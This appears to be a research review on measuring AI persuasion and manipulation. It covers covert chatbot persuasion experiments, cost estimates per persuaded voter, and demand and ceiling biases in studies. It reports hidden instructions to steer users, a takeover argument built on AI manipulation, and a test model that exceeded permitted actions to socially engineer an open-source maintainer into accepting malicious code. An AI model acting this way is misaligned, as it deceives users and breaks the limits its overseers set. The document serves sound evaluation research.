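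Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and threats to democracy, and few of its replies were overtly harmful. This result is hard to reconcile with the near-total compliance that Kowal and colleagues found in the same model, though the two groups may have used different kinds of prompts or defined harm differently. The critical level depends on whether the model's attempts at manipulation would succeed, which neither group tested.

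Google DeepMind has kept the level since then, but still described it as "exploratory" when announcing the larger study in March (Google DeepMind, 2026). Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation as one of three misuse risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) again assesses a model against the manipulation level and includes tests by outsiders. The assessment against the level takes up about 11 pages, compared with about three for the whole discussion of manipulation in the Gemini 3 Pro report. But the chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections only on cyberattacks and on weapons. Google DeepMind seems to have put more work into measuring manipulation than into testing defences against it.

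## Covert persuasion over eight weeks

In most experiments so far, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In daily life, people mostly ask chatbots about other things, so a company that wanted to influence their politics would need its chatbot to wait for a relevant conversation or raise the subject unprompted. Raising it unprompted is conspicuous: in May 2025, xAI's Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the press soon noticed. In their eight-week experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues tested the quieter approach of waiting for a relevant conversation.

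### Three groups and one chatbot

The researchers built their own chatbot, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email and paid them to use it for about four weeks, so that they would get used to it. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups:

- 1,422 people used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their own position on basic income.
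- 1,106 people, the control group, used the chatbot without this instruction.
- 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

The model's hidden instruction was to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only after the conversation touched on jobs, taxes, automation or similar subjects. During these eight weeks, participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

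Participants answered one of three questions about basic income every week and all three in the final survey, before and after the survey chat. The study measured the covert effect from the answers before that chat, using the other two groups combined as the comparison, and the overt effect from the answers right after it. The covert estimate therefore includes any fading of the effect since the chatbot last raised the subject, which could have been weeks earlier, while the overt estimate includes almost none.

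Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.000 to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). When the researchers treated the $1,500 question as a ballot, the covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) and the overt conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The covert effect is significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned, but it would be borderline on a two-sided test. The tenfold gap is also imprecise. If the true covert effect is at the top of its interval, the overt conversation was about five times as effective, and if it is zero, the ratio is undefined. The weekly surveys showed no significant effect in any week and no sign of one building up.

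### Where the tenfold gap comes from

The chatbot had few chances to persuade, because basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. Velez and colleagues had picked the issue because it comes up naturally when people talk about money or work, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention it. The researchers then put an economic news story and some suggested economic topics on everyone's home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

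Some of these mentions hardly argued for anything. When the model was supposed to oppose basic income, it often listed the policy's benefits first. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its effect on them was

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51}\approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations}$$

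The table compares this estimate with others from the same project.

| Persuasion | Effect (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, everyone assigned to it | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Covert, people who heard an argument | 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
| Covert, people who heard an argument and had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | about 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Covert, on social media, with participants told to discuss it | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.24 |
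| Overt, one conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

Fewer relevant exchanges thus explain roughly a factor of two. Fading of the effect over time may explain another factor of two, because the effect was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the day before the survey. The researchers looked at this subgroup only after seeing the results, and membership depended on what people talked about. But the hidden instruction didn't change how many openings people gave, so the comparison within the subgroup is probably not badly biased.

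The rest of the gap, from 0.14 to 0.36, could come from weaker arguments, less attention, or inflated answers after the overt conversation. The models were able to persuade people openly. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific, open conversations about basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. But the covert chatbot had little room to argue. In conversations where it raised basic income, its sentences naming the subject came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat.

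Someone who wants help with a grocery budget may also skip a remark about basic income. The experiment can't separate this inattention from the weakness of the remark, because a longer argument both gives more reasons and takes up more of the reader's attention. A fourth group that read only the same two sentences just before the survey would have helped separate the two.

An earlier test with the same participants suggests that a hidden aim doesn't prevent persuasion. For about a week in July, half of them had a chatbot that secretly argued that social media is good for mental health, and the rest had one that gave a balanced account. The researchers paid both groups to discuss social media with their chatbot. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later. By the final survey, nine weeks after the test, the effect had fallen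 to 0.03 and was no longer significant. The main experiment used a different subject and control condition, so the effect sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, a chatbot with a hidden aim persuaded people much better when they were discussing the subject with it.

Inflated answers in the overt group are the hardest explanation to check. People in that group answered the same questions minutes apart, and their ratings of whether the assistant was trying to persuade them were 1.55 standard deviations higher than the control group's, so they could easily guess what the researchers were looking for. For this demand effect alone to explain the rest of the gap, it would have to account for 0.22 of the 0.36 overt effect, or about 60%. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the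 covert effect was so small.

They also found that more exposure did not lead to more persuasion. They used conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third heard 1.87 persuasive arguments on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect was no larger in the top third. However, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. If every argument had the same effect, the top third should have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more than the bottom third, and the standard error of that comparison is probably around 0.04.

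Participants noticed the covert persuasion a little. They rated the chatbot 0.13 standard deviations higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them, and were 0.11 standard deviations less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Both differences were more than three times the change in their attitudes. They didn't send significantly fewer messages, but they were paid for their conversations. A company using covert persuasion would have to weigh a small gain in influence against the risk of losing users.

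### Receiving a message and accepting it

Political scientists have a standard account of why persuasion is harder outside a study. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take it from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter first has to *receive* a message and then has to *accept* it:

$$\text{average effect}=\text{share who receive the message}\times\text{effect on those who receive it}$$

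Most persuasion experiments expose nearly all participants to a message and measure whether they accept it. Chen and colleagues wanted to estimate the cost of both exposure and acceptance. They first showed that a chatbot and a human persuader were about equally good at getting people to accept a message. In an experiment with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points. Five weeks later, about 5 points remained for each. A second experiment, with shorter campaign ads and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, again found no advantage for the chatbot.

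They then estimated the cost of winning one additional supporter by dividing the cost of reaching a person by the lasting effect on that person. To find the cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot, they advertised one on Meta's platforms, first offering people no payment and then a $1 reward. The first campaign cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
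|---|---|---|---|
| Video ad on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta ad and $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |

The chatbot seems cheaper than the ad because Chen and colleagues assumed that the ad would have only 1% as much effect outside a survey as inside one. This was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median was 14%, which would put the ad's cost at about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues also assumed that chatbots lose none of their effect outside a survey. If chatbots lost half of it, their cost would double to between $96 and $148 per persuaded voter, which is no better than the ad even on the 1% assumption.

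Stronger models have changed the second factor since then. In their 2026 tests, Chen and colleagues found that newer chatbots were about 50% more persuasive than an ad. That advantage, if it lasted, would lower the chatbot costs to roughly $32–$49, still several times the $7 that the median expert's answer implies for ads.

Scale is the other obstacle. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US, enough for 5,500 extra supporters. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad with the reward, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. By the same assumptions, showing that ad to 130 million Americans would produce about 57,000 supporters. A month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and produce 21,000. The two methods would produce almost the same number of supporters per person who sees an ad. So the claim that ordinary ads are much easier to scale than the chatbot is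 convincing if people are recruited through Prolific, but less so if they are recruited through Meta.

A company that runs a popular chatbot is in a different position from a campaign, because its users are already there. The covert effect in the basic income experiment was 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points out of 100, averaged over everyone assigned to it. This is several times the 0.2 points that a texting campaign could expect at the 1.7% reply rate that Tadepalli reported. The company reaches many people with a weak message, while the campaign has a strong message that hardly anyone receives. (The participants were being paid to use the chatbot, so ordinary users would probably give it fewer openings.)

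### Little sign of persuasion in elections

In November 2026, Tadepalli argued that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, the effects should be visible by now. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign influence operations have not done well either. OpenAI's first report on them covered five operations that had used its models, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far propaganda spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

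The election result is weak evidence because an election has no control group, and a four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of a few tenths of a point. The studies mostly measured persuasion in conversation, so AI-generated ads are also a poor test of their findings. Tadepalli's evidence on attention is better. The low reply rate and the posts without an audience show persuasion failing before anyone could accept or reject an argument.

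Tadepalli restricts the argument to politics and social media. Linch defines persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships and deceiving people, but the basic income experiment tested neither. The experiment covered one issue and hid persuasion in only one way, as a passing remark. Velez and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately kept their instruction restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive.

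Users of an AI companion, for example, return by choice and bring up their own problems, so it doesn't have to wait for an opening in a conversation about something else. They may also trust it more than participants trusted a chatbot they had used for a month. In the basic income experiment, people who trusted the chatbot beforehand moved by 0.060 standard deviations and the others by 0.021, but this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.38).

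Hidden steering can have large effects when people ask for advice on the decision itself. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about choices such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points for financial decisions and up to 20 for emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. The researchers set the scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would follow such advice in their own lives. But it suggests that the reliance on a passing remark, rather than the secrecy, limited the persuasion in the basic income experiment.

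Few people currently give chatbots such an opportunity to persuade them about elections. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, which found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Scams and pressure on chosen individuals also differ in that they can do serious harm without changing many minds. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* makes this point about the most severe, criminal topics, and warns that tests can miss vulnerable people. An average can also hide them, since the covert effect of 0.05 points could come entirely from 2.5% of people moving two points. The average is a reasonable summary for a vote on basic income, but not for a scam, which can succeed by persuading only that 2.5%.

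## How demand and ceiling effects bias each measure

Demand effects may have inflated some of the largest results so far, such as the effect of open persuasion about basic income. Ceiling effects bias results downward. The two biases rarely cancel out, and their size depends on the measure.

### Telling participants the hypothesis

Experimenters can test whether participants try to please them by telling some participants what the study is supposed to show. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, did this with five well-known political science designs and more than 12,000 participants. In one design, participants read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some of the articles stressed the group's right to free speech. In another, they chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Before the task, randomly chosen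 participants read either a hint about the hypothesis or an explicit statement of it. If participants try to help confirm the hypothesis, the treatment effect should be larger among those who received this information.

The treatment effect wasn't detectably larger even when Mummolo and Peterson told some participants to expect one result and others to expect the opposite. They then offered $0.25 for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online job site where many people take surveys regularly, the bonus raised the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about going to war with a democracy. It added five points in an experiment about welfare, a borderline significant increase. The same bonus had no detectable effect among participants from the survey company Qualtrics, who seemed to pay less attention.

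Some people may also guess the hypothesis unaided and adjust their answers. To check this, Mummolo and Peterson compared how participants who had and hadn't correctly guessed the purpose of one experiment responded in the next. The treatment effect was six points larger among those who had guessed correctly, about 38% of the sample, but the difference was not significant. If demand caused the whole difference, it would inflate a typical effect by two to three points out of 100.

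Mummolo and Peterson call this a conservative assumption, but it does not account for the uncertainty in the six-point estimate. The standard error is four points, so the true difference could be as large as 14 points, which would make the inflation about five points. That is well under half of the 12.9 points by which AI moved opinions in the contest with human experts, but more than three times the effect of each chatbot in the US presidential election experiment.

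### Putting bounds on the bias

The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, used similar statements to calculate how large the bias could be. Researchers tell one random group that they expect high answers and another that they expect low ones. The answer people would have given without any demand effect should lie between the two averages. For a treatment effect, the bounds are

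$$\bar{Y}^{-}_{\text{treatment}}-\bar{Y}^{+}_{\text{control}}\;\le\;\text{true effect}\;\le\;\bar{Y}^{+}_{\text{treatment}}-\bar{Y}^{-}_{\text{control}}$$

where the plus sign marks people who heard that the researchers expect high answers, and the minus sign marks people who heard the opposite.

In seven online experiments, about 19,000 people did one of 11 standard economics tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. A weak statement told them that the researchers expected people to do more, or less, of something (such as investing) than they normally would. A strong one began "You will do us a favor if you". The gap between people told "more" and those told "less" averaged 0.13 standard deviations with the weak statement and about 0.6 with the strong one.

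In the earlier example about free bus travel, final agreement averaged 62 after the persuasive chat and 52 after the gardening chat, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With the weak statement, each group's average could fall anywhere in a range of about three points (0.13 × 25), for instance from 60.5 to 63.5 and from 50.5 to 53.5. The true effect would lie between 7 points (60.5 − 53.5) and 13 points (63.5 − 50.5). With the strong statement, each range would be 15 points wide and the true effect would lie between −5 and 25. Because that range includes zero, it wouldn't show that the chat worked.

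The method assumes that people on average go along with what the researchers seem to want, and that the statement is at least as strong a hint of this as anything in the experiment itself. De Quidt and colleagues consider the weak statement sufficient for most studies, because few experiments make their purpose that obvious. But a chatbot that has argued for free buses for ten minutes may well make the purpose clearer than one sentence from the researchers does. A cautious researcher would then need a stronger statement, which might produce bounds too wide to be useful.

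### From a survey to a conversation

Neither team tested conversations, where there are good reasons to expect more demand. Participants in an ordinary survey experiment see only one version of the material, so the experiment's purpose is hard to work out. Only 33% of Mummolo and Peterson's participants picked the right hypothesis from a short list when they hadn't been told it. Telling them raised that share by just 10 to 22 percentage points in the first two surveys.

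Their null result therefore partly reflects inattention. If an explicit statement makes 20% of people newly aware of the hypothesis and only those people adjust their answers, a five-point shift in each of them moves the average by just one point, which would be very hard to detect. In a persuasion experiment, by contrast, nearly everyone probably knows which view the chatbot is arguing for.

A conversation also restores some of the personal contact that a survey removes. Mummolo and Peterson note that demand effects in laboratories come mainly from subtle cues that researchers give participants in person. A chatbot doesn't pass on researchers' cues, but it expresses sympathy and asks people what they think, and some may find it awkward not to concede anything. In the contest with experts, participants didn't even know whether their partner was a person.

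Some people resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. De Quidt and colleagues looked for such people by having participants do a task twice, the second time with a strong request to respond a certain way. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change their behaviour and only 5% did the opposite. However, people may resist a political lecture more than a polite request for a favour.

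Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed what an AI argued without hiding its aim. In Canada and Poland, Lin and colleagues told some of their chatbots to avoid facts. The study's peer-review file, Rand's *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, includes an example in which a chatbot compared Mark Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, then encouraged the participant to vote. Its support for Carney was obvious. Avoiding facts cut the effect by more than half in both countries. If participants had simply agreed with whatever the chatbot wanted, the chatbots that avoided facts should have worked as well as those that used them.

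Demand could explain at most roughly the part of the effect that remained when the chatbot argued without facts, which was about 40% in Canada and 20% in Poland. This limit is rough because people may feel less pressure to agree with a chatbot that gives them poor reasons. The contest with experts also suggests that demand doesn't explain the whole effect, since the slowed-down AI pushed the same policies as the unrestricted one but moved opinions by 4.2 points less.

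None of the referees in the peer-review file raised demand effects in three rounds of comments. The closest comment was that people who choose to talk to a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Other referees asked how the researchers had introduced the AI. The researchers replied that participants had read that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental. According to Nature Asia's summary, however, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The cover story may have hidden the purpose at first, but probably not after three rounds of campaigning. It may also have made the AI more persuasive, since people might trust a campaigner more if researchers have just called it neutral.

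### Politeness, repeated questions and free money

Ratings are the easiest answers to inflate, because a participant who thinks a low score would be rude can give a higher one without changing an opinion or giving up money. If participants are equally polite about every message, the scores rise but the differences between messages stay the same. Those differences become unreliable when participants are more polite to some persuaders than to others, for example to a partner they believe is human. A good overall impression can also raise ratings on individual questions, which may be why participants rated the AI above the canvassers on every strategy for winning donations.

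Researchers usually measure immediate attitude change by asking the same question twice, which creates two opposite pressures. Participants may raise their answer to please the researchers, or stick to it to avoid seeming fickle. Mummolo and Peterson cite a study of how long opinion change lasts in which a key question appeared only in the final survey, so that people wouldn't feel pressure to keep their opinions stable. It is unclear which pressure is usually stronger. But repetition doesn't seem to make people much more compliant, since de Quidt and colleagues found that people who did a task twice responded to the strong request much like people who did it once.

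Dropping the first question would remove both pressures, but the study would need many more participants. If people's first and final answers correlate at .8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance in the final answers (0.8² = 0.64). A study without the first question would therefore need about 1/(1 − 0.64) ≈ 2.8 times as many participants for the same precision. To test for these pressures with fewer participants, researchers could drop the first question for a random fifth of them and see whether the effect changes. They could also ask the question a week earlier.

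Demand may also bias behavioural outcomes in which people give away money that the researchers have just handed them, even though giving costs them money. This closely resembles the *dictator game*, in which a person divides a sum between themselves and someone else, and which was among the tasks most sensitive to demand. People who heard "less" gave 17% less than people who heard "more" even with the weak statement, and 42% less with the strong one. When people played twice, a strong request to give more raised their giving by 0.51 standard deviations, according to the *Online Appendix* by de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth.

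In the Save the Children experiment, a ten-minute conversation with the AI raised giving by 21 pence out of £1. If donations had a standard deviation of 35 pence, which is a guess, 0.51 standard deviations would be about 18 pence. One sentence from the researchers might therefore have raised giving by nearly as much as the AI did.

Using real money doesn't solve this problem by itself. De Quidt and colleagues found that people responded to demand about as strongly when the choice was real as when it was imaginary. Choices about the imaginary 100 euros in the study by Carrillo and colleagues may therefore be no more affected by demand than choices about a real one-pound bonus. Higher financial stakes might still help. In a typing task, people were about 3.5 times as sensitive to the strong request when their pay didn't depend on effort as when it did.

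Some compliance is part of what a donation experiment should measure. Street fundraisers get money from people who find it hard to say no, and charities can still use that money. De Quidt and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on work incentives, where the experimenter stands in for an employer whose wishes would matter in real life too. Giving because the chatbot asked is therefore a real effect of the chatbot, but researchers can't tell from the amount donated whether people gave for that reason or because the researchers seemed to want it, which would be a bias.

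Demand effects bias comparisons less when both persuaders have the same aim. The AI and the canvassers both asked for money for Save the Children in the same study, so most of the demand effect should cancel out of the AI's 15-pence lead. The same applies to Google DeepMind's tests, where the control group's cards support the same option as the model. An unrelated control chat about gardening is better for measuring the whole effect of persuasion, but it removes less of the demand effect.

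### Whether lasting effects rule out compliance

A common reply to worries about demand effects is that people wouldn't keep up a polite answer for months. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument about their follow-up, five to ten months after the conversations. The argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained of the AI's original 12.9-point effect. The other 11 points could have been real changes of opinion that faded or polite answers that people stopped giving after the session.

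Let $G$ be the genuine change right after the conversation, $D$ the demand effect, and $r$ the share of the genuine change that lasts. If nobody is still being polite at follow-up, then

$$G+D=12.9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r\times G=1.9$$

There are two equations but three unknowns, so very different combinations fit the results equally well.

| Demand effect right after | Genuine change right after | Share of genuine change that lasted |
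|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 12.9 points | 15% |
| 6.4 points | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 11.0 points | 1.9 points | 100% |

The scenario in the last row is very unlikely because the persuaders' facts and speed made such a difference, but persistence alone doesn't rule it out. Any demand effect in the first measurement also makes retention look too low, because researchers divide by that inflated measurement.

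Even the remaining 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3) are about as large as the inflation of two to three points that Mummolo and Peterson thought possible. Participants might recognise the question and remember which side the chatbot took. They might also repeat their earlier answer to be consistent, even if they first gave it out of politeness. Both are plausible after one month, but few people will remember a 14-minute chat well ten months later.

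The AI's lead over the human persuaders at follow-up was small, at 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), but it is better evidence because both groups of participants had heard a case for the same policies and had similar reasons to be polite. Return rates also did not differ between the two groups.

The second donation decision is harder to interpret. It showed no detectable effect of the earlier conversation, which would happen either if people had originally given to please someone or if the conversation had made them more generous only temporarily.

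A stricter test would ask the question among many others in a survey that looks unrelated and comes from a different sender. More participants would probably drop out, and the researchers would need consent to link the answers. Hiding the persuasion itself, as in the basic income experiment, also reduces demand, but it changes how much persuasion people receive.

### How a ceiling hides a stronger persuader

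Suppose three people start at 50, 70 and 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the scale had no upper limit, one chatbot would raise each person's score by 20 points and a stronger one would raise it by 40.

| Starting opinion | Measured change, weaker chatbot | Measured change, stronger chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 30 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 16.7 | 26.7 |

The stronger chatbot is twice as persuasive, but its measured effect is only 1.6 times as large. The result for the person who starts at 90 doesn't show which chatbot is more persuasive.

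Ceiling effects make retention look higher than it is, whereas demand effects make it look lower. Suppose a chatbot's true effect is 40 points right after the conversation and 20 points three months later, so true retention is 50%. If a ceiling reduces the measured effects to 26.7 and 16.7 points, measured retention is about 63%, because the ceiling cuts more off the larger effect.

The same arithmetic can make a persuader's lead seem to depend on the audience. In the example, the stronger chatbot leads by 20 points among people who start at 50 and by 10 among those who start at 70, but has no lead among those who start at 90. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points at the 75th.

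A ceiling could produce this pattern even though the average effects are only about 13 points for the AI and seven for the humans, because some people may move much further than the average. If a third of people would move by 40 points and the rest not at all, the average would be about 13, but anyone in that third who started above 60 would hit the ceiling. In one of the conspiracy studies, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points.

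Alternatively, persuasion might close a fixed share of the distance to full agreement. If the 25th and 75th percentiles were at 30 and 70, for example, the AI's lead would be 12% of the remaining distance in both groups (8.7/70 and 3.7/30). In that case, people who mostly agree really would change less, and the smaller lead among them wouldn't result from the scale's upper limit. With a hard ceiling, the average understates the AI's lead. Both explanations can fit the same results, so the pattern alone doesn't show which is right.

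People who initially opposed the policy provide a cleaner comparison because none of them started near the top of the scale. After the conversation, 48% of the opponents who talked to the AI supported the policy, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

The US election experiment had a more severe ceiling problem. According to the replies in Rand's file, a large fraction of participants started at exactly 0 or 100 on the scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. A chatbot that argues for Harris can't raise the score of someone who already supports her completely. If everyone had started at one end or the other, in equal numbers, each chatbot could have moved only half of its audience. Given the 2.9-point gap between the two groups, each chatbot would then have moved that half by 2.9 points, about twice the 1.4-point average across its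 whole audience.

One referee doubted that such movements matter, because somebody who goes from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote, which addresses this objection, and found an effect there too.

### Ceilings in ratings and yes-or-no outcomes

Rating scales also have a ceiling, and participants' ratings are often close to it. In Google DeepMind's policy conversations, participants rated the chatbot's knowledge 4.3 out of 5, so a better chatbot could have scored at most 0.7 points higher. Politeness makes this worse by raising every score. OpenAI's ChangeMyView percentiles compressed the differences between good models for a similar reason.

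A petition has a ceiling effect because some people would sign it anyway. If 18 of 100 people sign after a neutral chat, a persuader has 82 others to win over, but if 80 sign, only 20 are left. At the low end, someone who becomes much keener but still doesn't sign counts as unchanged. A yes-or-no outcome therefore detects persuasion best when many people are close to deciding. The same chatbot could look weak both on a petition that nearly everyone likes and on one that hardly anyone would consider.

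Donations from a £1 bonus are capped at £1. Someone the AI persuaded to give the whole bonus may have been willing to give £5. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the bonus from £0.50 to £4 in their first petition experiment. Comparing donations across these amounts is one way to find out how many people the cap affects.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to choose issues on which people's initial ratings leave room for change, as Hackenburg and colleagues and the 2026 conspiracy study did. The results may then not apply to firm believers or strongly held opinions. Average support can also mislead, because an average of 50 could come from a country of undecided people or one where half are at 0 and half at 100.

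Researchers can instead reduce ceiling effects by choosing which participants to analyze. Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, who refereed Lin and colleagues' election study, suggested an analysis without participants who already fully supported the AI's candidate. Lin and colleagues agreed that ceilings probably lowered their estimates, and pointed to their separate results for initial supporters and opponents. Results for opponents leave out any effect on supporters, such as persuading them to turn out. Measuring persuasion among opponents also requires a control group, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a less extreme one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Lin and colleagues had no neutral group, so they can't remove this drift from the before-and-after changes among opponents.

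Another option is to divide each person's change by the room they had to move. This is the right measure if persuasion closes a fixed share of the remaining distance, but it works poorly with a hard ceiling. In the example with three people, the weaker chatbot gains 40%, 67% and 100% of the available room, or 69% on average. The stronger one gains 80%, 100% and 100%, or 93% on average. The stronger chatbot is twice as persuasive but appears only 1.35 times as persuasive, a larger error than the 1.6 from the raw scores. The measure also exaggerates small movements near the top, since going from 98 to 99 counts as half the available room, and it is undefined for anyone who starts at 100.

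Statistical models for bounded scales, such as the *Tobit* model, deal with a hard ceiling more directly. A Tobit model treats an answer of 100 as "100 or more". For the stronger chatbot, it would treat the 40-point change as exact and the other two as minimums of 30 and 10 points, so it could in principle recover the true effect of 40. This requires assuming how opinions are distributed beyond the end of the scale, usually normally, and no answer on the scale can confirm that assumption. It is also unclear what an opinion of 130 out of 100 would mean.

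Adding harder questions can reduce ceiling effects while avoiding some of these assumptions. Someone who fully agrees that basic income is a good idea may still hesitate over $1,500 per month or higher taxes to pay for it. But a long list of questions about basic income makes the purpose of the study more obvious, which can increase demand effects.

When researchers compare persuaders, both biases tend to make them look more alike than they are. If two chatbots have true effects of 5 and 10 points and demand adds 3 points to each, the measured effects are 8 and 13, so the better one seems about 1.6 times as persuasive as the other instead of twice as persuasive. A ceiling would make them look even more alike. The table gives the most likely direction of each bias when researchers compare persuasion with an unrelated chat or, for ratings, one message with another.

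| Measure | Demand effect | Ceiling effect | Best check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness | Raises scores; distorts comparisons if people are more polite to some persuaders | Shrinks differences between good messages | Measure attitude change in separate groups who see the same messages |
| Immediate attitude change | Probably raises it, by an unknown amount in conversations | Lowers it, most of all for strong persuaders | Tell random groups to expect more or less change, and report results by starting opinion |
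| Durable attitude change | Raises it slightly, if at all; makes retention look too low | Lowers it a little; makes retention look too high | Ask again months later in a survey that seems unrelated |
| Behavioural outcome | Raises it, especially when people give away a bonus | Lowers it if many people would act anyway or give the maximum | Record actions outside the study, and vary what the action costs |

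## Which measure should anchor a threshold

Every measure of persuasion has biases, but a developer setting a dangerous-capability threshold still has to pick one. A good measure would represent the harm people fear, distinguish more persuasive models from less persuasive ones, and depend little on politeness or the limits of a scale. Researchers would also need to be able to get results before the model is released, at a reasonable cost and without seriously harming anyone.

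The harm is hard to specify because persuasion could do damage in very different ways. Swinging an election takes small effects on many people, while a scam takes a large effect on a few. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, is most concerned about an AI takeover, and argues that superhuman manipulation would be a key capability in many of the earliest routes to one. Tadepalli describes how an AI that can't yet act in the world by itself could convince people to act on its behalf. It might only need to persuade one person with the right access.

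The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that during testing in the summer of 2026, a model working on a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The average opinion shift among a thousand survey participants is a poor guide to whether a model could succeed at this.

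### Ratings and immediate attitude change

Ratings are a bad anchor for a threshold, even though they are cheap, quick and harmless to collect. They don't measure any of these harms, they are unreliable for choosing between similar messages, and they understate the differences between good persuaders.

Immediate attitude change is a much better anchor for a threshold, because researchers can measure it in the same way for many models. The British experiments, for example, used a single design for 19 models and were precise enough to distinguish two versions of GPT-4o.

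A rough calculation shows how large this advantage is. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting that one model is 20% more persuasive than another, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people it needs to test per model is

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's answers. For attitudes, assume a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for people's first answers. For petitions, assume that about half of the participants sign. The effects in the table come from the contest with human experts and the March petition experiment.

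| Measure | Effect of recent AI | 20% of that effect | People needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate attitude change | 12.9 points | 2.58 points | about 530 |
| Petition signing | 19.7 pp | 3.94 pp | about 2,500 |
| Attitude change after 5–10 months | 1.9 points | 0.38 points | about 24,500 |

If 70% of participants return for the follow-up, the company would have to recruit about 35,000 people per model. Comparing two models would take 70,000 people, and Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the US when Chen and colleagues checked.

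But precision is only useful if the test conditions stay fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* reports that, in the same experiments, telling a model to emphasise facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. This is more than the 20% difference between models in the calculation above. A company could therefore get a model under a threshold by testing it with a mediocre prompt.

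The bigger problem is that a change of opinion is not itself a harm. The change may be for the better, it mostly fades in the political experiments, and it may not lead to any action.

### Behaviour and lasting change

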